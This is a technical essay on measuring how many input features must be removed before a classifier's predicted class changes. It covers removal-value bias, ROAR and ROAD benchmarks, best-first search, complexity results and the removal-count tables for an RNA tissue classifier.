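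When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with what remained visible. A vision transformer mostly kept its original prediction when the researchers dropped the same patches from its list of tokens.

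This bias can make a removal test useless for grading rankings. Jain and colleagues tested rankings from LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off. Removing regions in the order LIME gave for the ResNet changed its predictions no faster than using a random order or a ranking made for a different network. For the transformer, removing regions in the order of its own LIME ranking was clearly the fastest.

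Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give a formula for this missingness bias. Let p_k be the share of intact inputs that the classifier assigns to class k, and q_k the share after the analyst removes each feature with some fixed probability:

missingness bias = sum over classes k of q_k · ln(q_k / p_k)

The bias is zero if removal leaves the shares of blood and brain unchanged, and 0.37 if it shifts them from 50% each to 90% blood and 10% brain. A skew like this distorts any comparison of classes. Blood would seem very stable and brain fragile, because removing almost anything pushes the prediction towards blood.

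Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that a network's output for an unfamiliar input also depends partly on accidents of training. Suppose someone trains BERT, a pretrained language model, to label single words as positive or negative, and then replaces each word with a mask token. Every word becomes the same input, which never occurred in the sentiment data. The network's output for that input depends largely on factors such as its earlier training and random seed, yet every word's importance is measured against that output.

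### The deployed classifier or a retrained one

One reply is that the analyst wants to explain the classifier people use, including its strange reactions. Hase and colleagues partly agree. They say that for a single trained network, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the output to change. If the altered inputs had been in the training data, training would have produced a different network.

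The removal count is correct for the deployed classifier whatever the removal value, but a flip is harder to interpret. It shows only that the classifier predicts a different class for the altered input, which may or may not be because the replaced features held the evidence for the original class.

Hooker and colleagues tried to separate the two causes with remove and retrain (ROAR). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour, trained new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. They tested 18 ranking methods on three sets of photographs, training five new networks for each altered dataset. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random order, and usually did worse. The methods that clearly beat a random order used the squares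 or the variance of scores from many noisy copies of each image.

However, retraining changes what the test measures, as a small experiment in the same paper illustrates. The data have 16 features, four of which carry information about the label, and all 16 share a common source of noise. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until informative features were removed too. They conclude that the test without retraining gives the wrong answer. But a linear model can use the uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the original model probably did rely on them. ROAR measures whether the remaining data still allow a good prediction, while a removal count depends on whether this particular model changes its answer. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise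 treats ROAR as a guide to the key features of a dataset more than to those of one network. ROAR also scores a whole set of rankings together, so it can't give a count for a single input.

Retrained networks can also learn to predict the class from the pattern of removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe a task in which the classifier must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. If a good ranking removes the object, the blank area shows which side it was on. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they trained a network only on the positions of the removed pixels. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

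Rong and colleagues' alternative, remove and debias (ROAD), fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours are weighted 1/6 each and the four diagonal neighbours 1/12. If some neighbours are also missing, the software solves for all the missing pixels together. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, rankings of eight attribution methods barely agreed between tests with and without retraining (a rank correlation of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). ROAD raised the correlation to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore skip retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because it depends on neighbouring pixels being similar, whereas adjacent columns in a table of genes may be unrelated.

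A good ROAR or ROAD score may have little to do with the classifier. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before using them to rank pixels. Blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, probably because it gathers the removed pixels into blocks. On a set of bird photographs, removing one random rectangle covering half the image reduced the retrained classifier's accuracy to 28%, while removing half the pixels at random left it at 71%.

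### Training with masked inputs

Another solution is to include altered inputs in the classifier's original training. Hase and colleagues first measured how much accuracy ordinary text classifiers lose under five methods of removing tokens. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on two tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding how one sentence relates to another. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. All five methods removed the same tokens, so the differences in accuracy came from the method of removal.

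Attention masking and the mask token caused the smallest losses. Setting a token's internal vector to zero was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token. This isn't surprising, since zero has no special meaning in such a vector. Shortening the text was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. Averaging over words proposed by a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, perhaps because plausible words can also affect the prediction.

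For the masked training, Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training example with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on altered inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Networks trained with masking were also harder to sway by removing features. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best removals found by random search lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary networks and 31.6 points in those trained with masking. Some low removal counts in ordinary networks are therefore probably due to unfamiliar inputs. If the network trained with masking is deployed, its counts apply to the system in use, but an auditor examining a system that is already deployed can't rely on counts from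 a new network.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and correct its logits:

corrected logits = W · logits + b

The correction uses a matrix W and a vector b, chosen so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the original prediction for the intact one. This reduced missingness bias on medical images, text and tables. It seems poorly suited to removal counts, though, because it is designed to preserve the original class even when the removal has destroyed the evidence for it. It could therefore inflate the count.

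### How far rankings depend on the removal value

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found that pixel-flipping tests can rank the same attribution methods in contradictory ways. Picard and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 15 methods and 11 removal values, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the removal value.

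They also prove that, in a linear model, each method does best on the test that matches its formula. Zeroing a feature changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so ranking features by gradient times input gives the best order. Adding random noise to a feature changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, so ranking by the plain gradient is best.

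The standard replacement values that removed more information also made the images more unusual. But most of the deletion score came from early steps, when the images were still fairly typical inputs for the network. This suggests that unusual images affect low removal counts less than high ones.

Poolpol and colleagues compared four kinds of replacement on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches in the order given by each heatmap method and computed the area under the classifier's confidence curve. A smaller area means confidence fell faster.

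| Ranking | Black | Image's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The top two methods swap ranks, but by less than the statistical uncertainty. The comparison with random order matters more. With black patches, no method is much better than random, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are much better than random. Testing only black patches might have led an analyst to conclude that none of the heatmaps was worth using. The study covers one classifier with an accuracy of 57% and 116 test scans, so the exact figures may not apply to other systems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) also reports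 a deletion-based test that fails to distinguish real attributions from random pixels, and gives unusual inputs as the cause.

Some results hold across different replacements. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tests a DeepLIFT-style method on 1,000 images, replacing removed inputs first with an average colour and then with blurred values, and the method beats integrated gradients both times. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also uses two kinds of replacement, because scores can depend on the choice.

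### A rule for choosing

If some value in the data means absence, that value should stand for "removed", converted to the scale the network receives. For measurements with no such value, the training average is a reasonable default. Attention masking or a mask token is usually the best choice for transformers. If low values may be evidence, as in gene expression, the analyst should run the test with averages as well as zeros.

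The reference input used to rank inputs should match the value used to remove them. In the two-gene example, P scores 0.6 and Q scores −0.2 with a reference of zeros, but they score 0.3 and 1.0 with a reference of training averages. An analyst who ranks with zeros but removes with averages would replace P first and then Q, and report a count of 2 instead of 1. For text, Hase and colleagues used a row of mask tokens as the reference for integrated gradients.

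Before trusting the counts, the analyst should replace every feature at once and note the predicted class, since inputs of that class may look more stable than they are. Picard and colleagues found that networks confidently predicted some class for most fully replaced images. The analyst can also remove features in random order. If predictions change almost as early as they do in ranked order, either the ranking is poor or the removal value is causing many of the flips. Trying a second plausible removal value can help distinguish these explanations. If the conclusion depends on the value used, the analyst should report both results.

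## Removing features until the class changes

Once the analyst has a ranking and a removal value, the simplest way to get a count is to remove features in ranked order until the class changes. This takes few runs of the classifier, but a smaller set of features might have been enough. A search tries many sets, which takes much more computation. For most networks, neither method can prove that no smaller set exists.

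### Working down a fixed ranking

1. Run the classifier on the original input and record the predicted class and all the logits.
2. Rank the features once, from the highest class-difference score to the lowest.
3. Write the removal value in place of the highest-ranked feature that is still intact.
4. Run the classifier on the altered input and record the logits again.
5. Apply the stopping rule. If the class has changed as required, report the number of features removed so far.
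6. If not, go back to step 3. If the count has reached its limit, record the input as unresolved.

Features that already equal the removal value should stay out of the ranking, because replacing them adds to the count without changing the input.

For an untargeted flip, removal stops when the original class no longer has the highest logit. For a targeted flip, it stops when the named rival has the highest logit of all classes, not just a higher one than the original class. If the logits are 1.0 for blood (the original class), 1.2 for brain (the rival) and 1.5 for skin, the classifier predicts skin, so the targeted flip hasn't happened yet. When features are removed in the same order, an untargeted flip never takes more removals than a targeted one, because the prediction must leave the original class to reach the rival.

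With thousands of features, bisection looks like an attractive shortcut. The analyst removes the top half of the ranking and checks the class. If it has changed, the flip must have come earlier, so the next test removes the top quarter; if not, the next test removes the top three quarters. For 2,500 features this takes about 12 runs. But it finds the first flip only if the class, once changed, stays changed, and in a network the logit gap can rise again. Suppose a classifier treats a difference between features B and C as evidence for the current class:

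gap = A + |B − C| + 0.1·D − 0.5

All four features equal 1, and removal sets them to 0.

| Removed so far | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| A | −0.4 |
| A, B | 0.6 |
| A, B, D | 0.5 |
| A, B, D, C | −0.5 |

The removal count is 1, but bisection reports 4. It first tries two removals, finds the class unchanged and looks only at longer sequences, so it tries three removals next and then reports 4. Running the altered inputs through the network in large batches is a safer way to save time. The analyst can do this because the order is fixed, so all the altered inputs are known in advance.

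Removing 5% of the features at a time causes a similar problem. With 2,500 features, each step removes 125, so every count is rounded up to a multiple of 125. If every input in one class needs about 10 removals and every input in another needs about 100, both classes will have an average count of 125. Large steps can also miss a flip that reverses before the step ends. In the example above, removing two features at a time gives gaps of 0.6, 0.6 and −0.5, and again a count of 4 instead of 1. An analyst can correct the rounding by repeating the step in which the class changed, one feature at a time, but this doesn't recover the missed flips.

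### Best-first search

Martens and Provost designed a search called SEDC ("Search for Explanations for Document Classification") that needs no ranking in advance.

1. Remove each word on its own and record the class and the score. A word whose removal changes the class is an explanation by itself.
2. Put all the other words on a list of candidate sets, each with the score that remains after its removal.
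3. Take the candidate set that lowers the score most, and form every set that adds one more word to it.
4. Discard any new set that contains an explanation already found, because it has at least one word too many.
5. Run the classifier without the words in each new set. Record the sets that change the class as explanations and add the rest to the list.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are enough explanations or the search reaches its limit, which is 30 rounds in the published algorithm.
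7. Put words from each explanation back, singly and in combination. If the class still changes without them, keep the smaller set.

The list keeps candidates from earlier rounds, so the search can return to a smaller set when adding words to the current one stops helping. Ranking the features again after every removal doesn't allow this, because removals are never undone.

On one web page with 89 distinct words, SEDC found an explanation of four words. If such a search never backtracks, it needs 89 + 88 + 87 + 86 = 350 runs of the classifier to reach four words. Testing every set of up to four words would take about 2.6 million runs.

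### Why the search is exact for a linear two-class model

Martens and Provost prove that the first explanation SEDC finds is of minimum size if the model has two classes and a linear score. The features must be zero for absent words and positive for words in the document, as word counts are. The score is then a constant plus one contribution from each word:

score = constant + w1 + w2 + w3 + …

Here w1 is the largest contribution, w2 the next largest, and so on. The classifier predicts the class of interest when the score is above zero.

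Removing a word subtracts its contribution from the score, regardless of which other words are removed. Removing the r words with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score at least as much as removing any other r words. If the score is still above zero without those words, it will be above zero without any other r words. SEDC removes the word with the largest contribution first, then also removes the next largest, and so on. If the class first changes when k words are removed, then removing the top k − 1 did not change it, so removing any other k − 1 words would not have changed it either.

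Suppose the score is 1.0 and the largest contributions are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the top two words lowers the score to 0.1, and no other pair can lower it further. Removing the third word as well lowers it to −0.2, so the minimum is 3.

The proof also shows that such a model doesn't need a search. Working down a gradient-times-input ranking gives the same count.

With more than two classes, the guarantee can fail, as Martens and Provost warn for classifiers built from several two-class models. But if the classifier has one linear logit per class, their argument applies separately to the gap between the original class's logit and each rival's. For each rival, the analyst ranks the features by class-difference score and counts how many must be removed, in that order, before the gap falls below zero. The prediction changes as soon as any gap falls below zero, so the smallest count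 is the exact minimum for an untargeted flip.

The proof doesn't hold for a network with hidden layers, where the features' contributions don't simply add up. The feature that lowers the score most by itself may not belong to the pair that lowers it most.

### The three-input network, step by step

The network from the discussion of saturation shows how this happens. Its output is y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + 0.1·x3, and it predicts class 1 if y exceeds 0.5. All three inputs equal 1. With so few inputs, every possible removal is easy to list.

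| Inputs set to zero | y | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | Yes |
| x1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| x2 | 1.1 | Yes |
| x3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| x1, x3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| x2, x3 | 1.0 | Yes |
| x1, x2 | 0.1 | No |
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | No |

Ranking by gradient puts x3 first, with x1 and x2 tied. Removing x3 and then x1 leaves y at 1.0, and the class changes only when x2 is removed too, so the count is 3. DeepLIFT ranks x1 and x2 above x3, so its count is 2.

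Best-first search begins with the three single removals. None changes the class, but removing x3 lowers the output most, so the search expands the set {x3}. Removing either x1 or x2 along with x3 is not enough. The next expansion removes all three inputs, which changes the class, so the first explanation has three inputs. Pruning then puts x3 back, which leaves y at 0.1, still below the threshold. Putting back x1 or x2 as well would restore class 1, so the final set is {x1, x2}. This is a minimum set because no single removal changes the class.

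### Minimal sets and minimum sets

Pruning succeeded because the smallest set was part of the larger one. A five-input version of the network shows what can happen otherwise:

gap = 3·[1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)] + x3 + 0.8·x4 + 0.8·x5 − 3.1

With every input at 1, the gap is 2.5. Removing x1 or x2 alone leaves the gap unchanged, while removing x3 lowers it to 1.5. Best-first search therefore removes x3 first, then x4 (gap 0.7) and x5 (gap −0.1), and reports three inputs. Pruning can't shorten this set, because putting back any of the three restores the original class. Yet removing just x1 and x2 gives a gap of −0.5, so this pair is the minimum removal set, even though the set of three is minimal. Removing inputs in a fixed order by DeepLIFT score would have found the pair at once, since x1 and x2 score 1.5 each and the other inputs score 1.0 or less.

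Researchers who study these problems formally often call a minimal set "subset-minimal" and a minimum set "cardinally minimal". Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than a minimum one.

Even proving that a set is minimal requires testing every smaller combination of the features in it. In the four-feature example, if the analyst removes B, C and A in that order, the class changes only after the third removal. Putting back any one feature restores the original class, so checking one feature at a time would suggest that all three are necessary, even though removing A alone is enough. Testing every smaller combination takes 32,766 runs for a set of 15 features and more than a billion for a set of 30.

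Martens and Provost include combinations in their definition of pruning, but they never saw an explanation that needed this in their experiments. They also tried a second repair, which exchanges some words of an explanation for fewer other words from the document. This would turn x3, x4 and x5 into x1 and x2. They limited it to exchanges of up to five words and skipped any exchange with more than 5,000 possible combinations. It shortened fewer than 1% of explanations, by one word each, and could take two hours for a single explanation, so they left it out of their main results. It is encouraging that so few explanations got shorter, but the limits left many possible exchanges untried.

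Best-first search goes wrong in both small networks because it starts by removing features one at a time, so it misses evidence that several features share. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) presents FRED, a method that starts from random removals instead. FRED makes about 3,000 copies of a text, replacing each word with probability one half. It scores a set of words by comparing the classifier's average confidence on the copies where all of those words were replaced with its average on all copies. It tests all single words, then all pairs, and so on up to ten words, without running the classifier again.

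In the three-input network, the average output is 0.8 when each input is set to zero with probability one half. Always zeroing x1 or always zeroing x2 lowers that average by 0.25, while always zeroing x3 lowers it by only 0.05. Random removal therefore ranks the duplicates, x1 and x2, first, because each is often the only one of the two left.

However, the estimates become unreliable for larger sets. The chance that ten given words are all missing from a copy is 1 in 1,024, so the estimate for a ten-word set depends on about three of 3,000 copies. Also, FRED stops when the average confidence falls by a chosen share, 15% by default, rather than when the class changes. An analyst could use it to propose sets but would still have to remove each set from the otherwise intact text to get a removal count.

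### Linear and nonlinear models of web pages

Martens and Provost tested SEDC on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. Half of the pages had adult content. They trained two support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. One was linear, and the other used a radial basis function (RBF), which curves the boundary by measuring how similar a page is to stored training pages.

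| | Linear | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Pages explained within 30 words | 84% | 82% |
| Average words in the smallest explanation | 15.1 | 11.1 |
| Average time to the first explanation | about 3 seconds | about 169 seconds |

The RBF model took far longer because each run of the classifier was slow. The search itself didn't have to backtrack more.

By the theorem, 15.1 is the true average minimum for the linear model on the pages the search explained. For the RBF model, 11.1 is only an upper bound on this minimum, so the RBF model does need fewer words on average for the explained pages.

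If SEDC found no explanation of 30 words or fewer for a page classified by the linear model, none exists, but for the RBF model the search might have missed one. Martens and Provost show one page that needed 40 words because many words each gave a little support to the "adult" class. Both averages leave out such pages, so they are too low as estimates for the whole collection.

A page rarely had just one shortest explanation. On average, SEDC found 12 equally short explanations per page for the linear model and 18 for the RBF model. The number of words that must be removed to change a page's class may therefore be well defined, even though many different sets of that many words would work.

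### How hard it is to find the minimum

The obvious way to be certain is to test every single feature, then every pair, then every triple, until the class changes. A network with 2,500 inputs has about 3.1 million pairs and 2.6 billion triples. At 10,000 runs per second, the pairs take about five minutes, the triples three days and the sets of four about five years. (Martens and Provost give twice as many runs for pairs and six times as many for triples, because their formula counts the same set once for every order of its words.)

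A cleverer method might avoid most of these tests. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied whether such a method could work for every network. The method would have to decide whether changing at most k yes-or-no features can change a model's prediction.

For a perceptron, which compares a single weighted sum with a threshold, computing the answer takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The method, which is similar to the one in SEDC's proof, sorts the features by how far switching each one would move the sum towards the other class, then switches the top k.

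For a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary network with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and a method for one would lead to methods for all of them. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

Barceló and colleagues study a slightly different problem from removal, because they allow a feature to change from 0 to 1 as well as from 1 to 0. Their proof uses only changes from 0 to 1. It starts from vertex cover, which is known to be NP-complete. Given a set of points with lines between some of them, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has at least one chosen end. The proof builds a network with one feature per point, all set to 0, whose class changes when the points whose features are switched to 1 cover every line.

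Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 turns these additions into removals. Let every feature start at 1, and let the network compute

gap = sum over all lines (i, j) of ReLU(x_i + x_j − 1) − 0.5

Each line adds 1 to the gap while both its ends are present and 0 once either is missing. The gap falls below zero only when the removed features touch every line, so the minimum removal set is the smallest vertex cover. Finding the minimum is therefore hard even if the analyst can only set features to zero and the network has a single hidden layer.

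In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove stronger results that cover the case where removed features are set to zero. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can find the smallest set of features whose removal changes a neural network's predicted class, or even guarantee a set within some fixed multiple of the smallest size. Finding a minimal set is also hard.

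Even approximating the smallest set of removals that changes the class is NP-hard. Suppose a network computes whether a logical formula is true, and the formula is false for the current input, which sets every variable to "true". Removing a feature makes its variable "false", so any set of removals that changes the class makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a set exists is a classic NP-complete problem. A method that guaranteed a set no more than 1,000 times the smallest size would have to find a set whenever one exists, so it would solve that problem too.

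The argument for minimal sets uses a network that also changes its class when every feature is missing. Removing the full set of features then always changes the class, but the full set is minimal only if removing any smaller set does not. A method that always returned a minimal set would therefore again determine whether the formula can be true.

The reverse question, how few features an analyst must keep to preserve the prediction, is no easier. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, prove that it is NP-complete for networks with ReLU units when the other features take fixed baseline values. With n features, finding a set at most n^(1−ε) times the size of the smallest is also NP-hard, for any ε above zero. Keeping all n features gives a set at most n times the size of the smallest, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result unless P = NP.

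All these theorems concern the worst case. They rely on networks designed to encode a puzzle, and a network trained on tissue samples may be much easier. But they rule out a fast method that always works, so anyone using a fast search needs other evidence that its counts are close to the minimum.

### Exact solvers

For small networks, an analyst can get proof from mixed-integer linear programming. It describes the network with linear equations and inequalities, plus a binary variable for each ReLU unit that marks whether the unit is active. A solver then either finds an input that satisfies all the conditions or proves that none exists.

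Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, used a solver to find minimal sets of features whose values must change to alter a network's predicted class. Their networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and were trained on 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. The method first lets every feature take any value in its range, then fixes the features at their original values one at a time. After each is fixed, the solver checks whether the class can still change. If it can, the feature stays fixed; otherwise it is freed again. The features still free at the end form the minimal set.

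The method finished on all 3,755 predictions tested, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. The sets had about two features on average, and the largest had 25.

A minimal set was often not the smallest. Ignatiev and colleagues compared their sets with those from DiCE, a heuristic that searches for changes to an input that alter the prediction. For the neural networks, DiCE changed fewer features in about 20% of cases. In a separate test on tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, the researchers tried to list every smallest set of changes, along with the values that produce a new class. The search exceeded the five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions.

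These results don't transfer directly to removal, because setting another feature to zero can undo a change of class, as in the four-feature example. Freeing more features never undoes a change of class, because a free feature can take any value, including its original one. So when features are free, testing them one at a time is enough to prove that the set is minimal.

The analyst can, however, give the solver the removal problem itself. Let r_j be 1 if feature j is removed and 0 if it is kept. With zero as the removal value, the task is to

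minimise r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n, with input j equal to x_j·(1 − r_j) and the logit gap below zero.

The solution is a minimum removal set for that gap. For an untargeted flip, the analyst solves the problem once for each rival and takes the smallest answer. A solver that runs out of time normally still returns a lower bound on the minimum and the best set it has found. The main doubt is whether the method can handle larger networks. The largest network that Ignatiev and colleagues solved had 1,121 trainable parameters, while a single hidden layer of 400 units on 2,500 inputs has a million weights.

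*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) targets models with many more features. It uses tools that test whether any small change to an input can alter its class, and gives algorithms that find the smallest set of features that must change to alter the class. As in the other work on formal explanations, the features can take new values instead of being set to zero.

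Another approach is to restrict the network. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks whose output is a sum of smaller networks, each of which reads only some of the features. If these smaller networks form small groups that share no features with each other, changes in one group can't affect another, and the paper obtains provably smallest sets of changes. In the simplest case, each smaller network reads a single feature, so setting that feature to zero always shifts the gap by the same amount. The proof for linear models then applies unchanged, and sorting the features by that shift gives the exact minimum removal count.

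For other large networks, a count from a fixed ranking or a heuristic search is only an upper bound. An analyst who tries several methods should therefore keep the smallest count and report it as, for example, "at most 12 features". Testing every small set gives a lower bound. If none of the 2,500 single removals changes the class, the minimum is at least 2, and if none of the 3.1 million pairs does either, it is at least 3. If a search has also found three features whose removal changes the class, the minimum is exactly 3.

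## Turning single counts into a table of class stability

A table of average removal counts shows which predicted classes are hard to change and which pairs of classes the prediction easily switches between. Fiosina and colleagues made such tables for networks that classify samples by their small RNAs, short molecules that mostly don't code for proteins.

### The data and the network

Many public expression datasets lack basic labels, and Fiosina and colleagues wanted to predict the missing tissue, sex and age from the RNA. They started with 4,243 labelled human samples from an online atlas, though not every sample was suitable for every task. Each sample had counts for about 35,000 small RNAs and about 5,600 "contaminants", sequences that may come from viruses or bacteria.

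| Task | Samples | Datasets | Inputs after filtering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue group | 2,215 | 105 | about 2,500 RNAs | 97–98% |
| Sex | 1,591 | 41 | about 2,500 RNAs, 2,000 contaminants | 77% |
| Age (up to 65, or older) | 888 | 27 | about 2,500 RNAs, 2,000 contaminants | 77% |

The researchers scaled each RNA to run from 0 to 1 and dropped any RNA with a count of zero in more than 30% of samples. Only about 8% of the tissue samples come from the brain, so an RNA found only there would be zero in over 90% of samples and be dropped. The removal counts are therefore based on RNAs that differ between tissues mostly in amount.

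The network has three hidden layers of 1,000, 250 and 250 units. For the tissue task it has about 2.8 million weights, far too many for the exact solvers described earlier, so every count is an upper bound on the smallest number of removals.

### Two scores and two stopping rules

Let C(i, j, k) be the DeepLIFT score of feature j for class k in sample i, with all zeros as the reference input. Fiosina, Fiosins and Bonn (2019), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Augmentation of sRNA Expression Profiles*, the preprint of the study, define two scores:

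D1(j, k) = average over samples i of class k of [C(i, j, k) − average over other classes k′ of C(i, j, k′)]

D2(i, j, k′) = C(i, j, y_i) − C(i, j, k′)

Here y_i is the labelled class of sample i. D2 is the class-difference score for one sample and one rival, while D1 averages over all rivals and all samples of a class. Suppose an RNA in a blood sample scores 3.0 for blood, 2.9 for brain and 0.4 for skin. Its D2 is 0.1 against brain and 2.6 against skin, so it comes late in the ranking against brain and early in the ranking against skin. D1 hides this difference because it uses the mean of the brain and skin scores, 1.65, so the sample adds 3.0 − 1.65 = 1.35 to the average.

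Fiosina and colleagues used D1 to pick the 300 most characteristic RNAs of each class, then set them to zero in the order given by D2. For the "similarity" table, they stopped when the prediction changed from class k to the chosen rival k′ (a targeted flip). For the "stability" table, they stopped when it changed to any other class (an untargeted flip). They then averaged the number of removals over the samples of each class.

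A low number in the similarity table means that removing a few inputs is enough to change the prediction from one class to the other. Unlike most measures of similarity, this number depends on the direction of the change. Changing a prediction from gland to blood may take far fewer removals than changing one from blood to gland. With only two classes, as for sex and age, the two stopping rules are identical.

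With more than two classes, the analyst must also choose a rival class, because D2 requires one even when any change of class ends the run. Fiosina and colleagues don't state which rival they used. Both of their tissue tables have ten rows and ten columns, so they may have made one ranking per rival. In that case, an analyst should take the lowest count for each sample before averaging. For example, one sample might need 5 removals with the ranking against blood and 20 with the one against epithelium, while a second sample needs 20 and 5. Both rankings average 12.5 removals, although 5 are enough to change the class of either sample.

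### The published counts

| Change of prediction | Average removals |
|---|---|
| Female to male | 15.9 |
| Male to female | 13.7 |
| Up to 65 to over 65 | 8.6 |
| Over 65 to up to 65 | 15.0 |

These are small numbers for networks with about 4,500 inputs. The tissue results are shown as heatmaps, where a stronger red means more removals. Brain, intestine and epithelium (a group that includes skin and breast) were stable. Urine, skeletal muscle and gland were unstable, and their predictions easily changed to epithelium or blood.

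Fiosina and colleagues think the differences most probably reflect how specific each group's RNA expression is and how much group-specific expression it has. If so, the classifier would still recognize a class with many characteristic RNAs after a few of them were zeroed.

Some evidence from their related work fits this explanation. In *Deep Learning and Random Forest-Based Augmentation of sRNA Expression Profiles*, Fiosina, Fiosins and Bonn (2019) took the 200 most important microRNAs (a type of small RNA) from a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and grouped them by expression. The brain cluster had 43 microRNAs, the intestine cluster 22 and the blood cluster only six. Brain and intestine are two of the three stable classes, but they describe no cluster for epithelium, the third.

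A simulation also shows that removal counts can rise with the amount of repeated evidence. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, classified 33 types of tumour from 16,335 genes. They ranked the genes with integrated gradients and replaced the top-ranked ones with their averages. They estimated that disturbing the predictions of a logistic regression, a linear classifier, requires removing the top 817 genes. In two simulated datasets of 15,000 genes with less repeated evidence, the number fell to 142 and 178.

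Bontonou and colleagues averaged the fall in the probability of the true class over all stages of removal, from no genes removed to all of them, so these figures are not exact removal counts. If the probability drops suddenly from 1 to 0 once a share s of the genes is removed, this average is 1 − s. An average of 0.95 therefore corresponds to such a drop after 5% of the genes, or 817, are removed. The more precise value they list, 0.957, would give about 700.

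### Other explanations for the differences

Class size could explain which classes unstable samples change to. Epithelium has 937 samples and blood 776, compared with 203 for intestine, 178 for gland, 177 for brain and 37 for embryonic tissue. The network may tend to predict one of the two large classes when the evidence is weak. However, size can't explain which classes are stable, because brain and gland are almost equally large but are at opposite ends of the stability ranking. Gland is a much more mixed group, combining prostate, testis, kidney, bladder, womb lining, tonsil and lymph node, while the brain group contains only parts of the brain.

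Another hypothesis, which Fiosina and colleagues did not test, is that the network classifies an input of all zeros as epithelium or blood. Each removal moves the sample closer to that input, so the predictions for unstable samples would tend to change to those classes whatever the samples' RNA. If the all-zero input is classified as epithelium, that class would also look stable. The hypothesis is weaker if the tissue counts are as low as those for sex and age, because a sample with 15 of 2,500 values set to zero is still far from all zeros.

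The earlier checks on a removal value would test this: classify an all-zero input, remove RNAs in random order, and repeat the test with training averages in place of zeros. The analyst should also note which class each sample changes to. If samples still change to epithelium and blood when RNAs are removed in random order, the ranking isn't the cause. If they no longer do so with averages, the zeros probably caused the pattern.

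Only six tissue groups had enough datasets for Fiosina and colleagues to hold one out and test the network on it, and urine and muscle were not among them. If all the urine samples come from one experiment, the network may detect that laboratory's methods as well as the tissue. The removal count for urine would then partly measure how easily zeroing inputs removes the effect of those methods on the data.

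The results for sex and age are harder to interpret because each network misclassifies about 23% of samples. D2 starts from the labelled class, but the network already predicts another class for a misclassified sample before any inputs are removed. Fiosina and colleagues don't state whether they left these samples out, counted them as zero or started from the predicted class.

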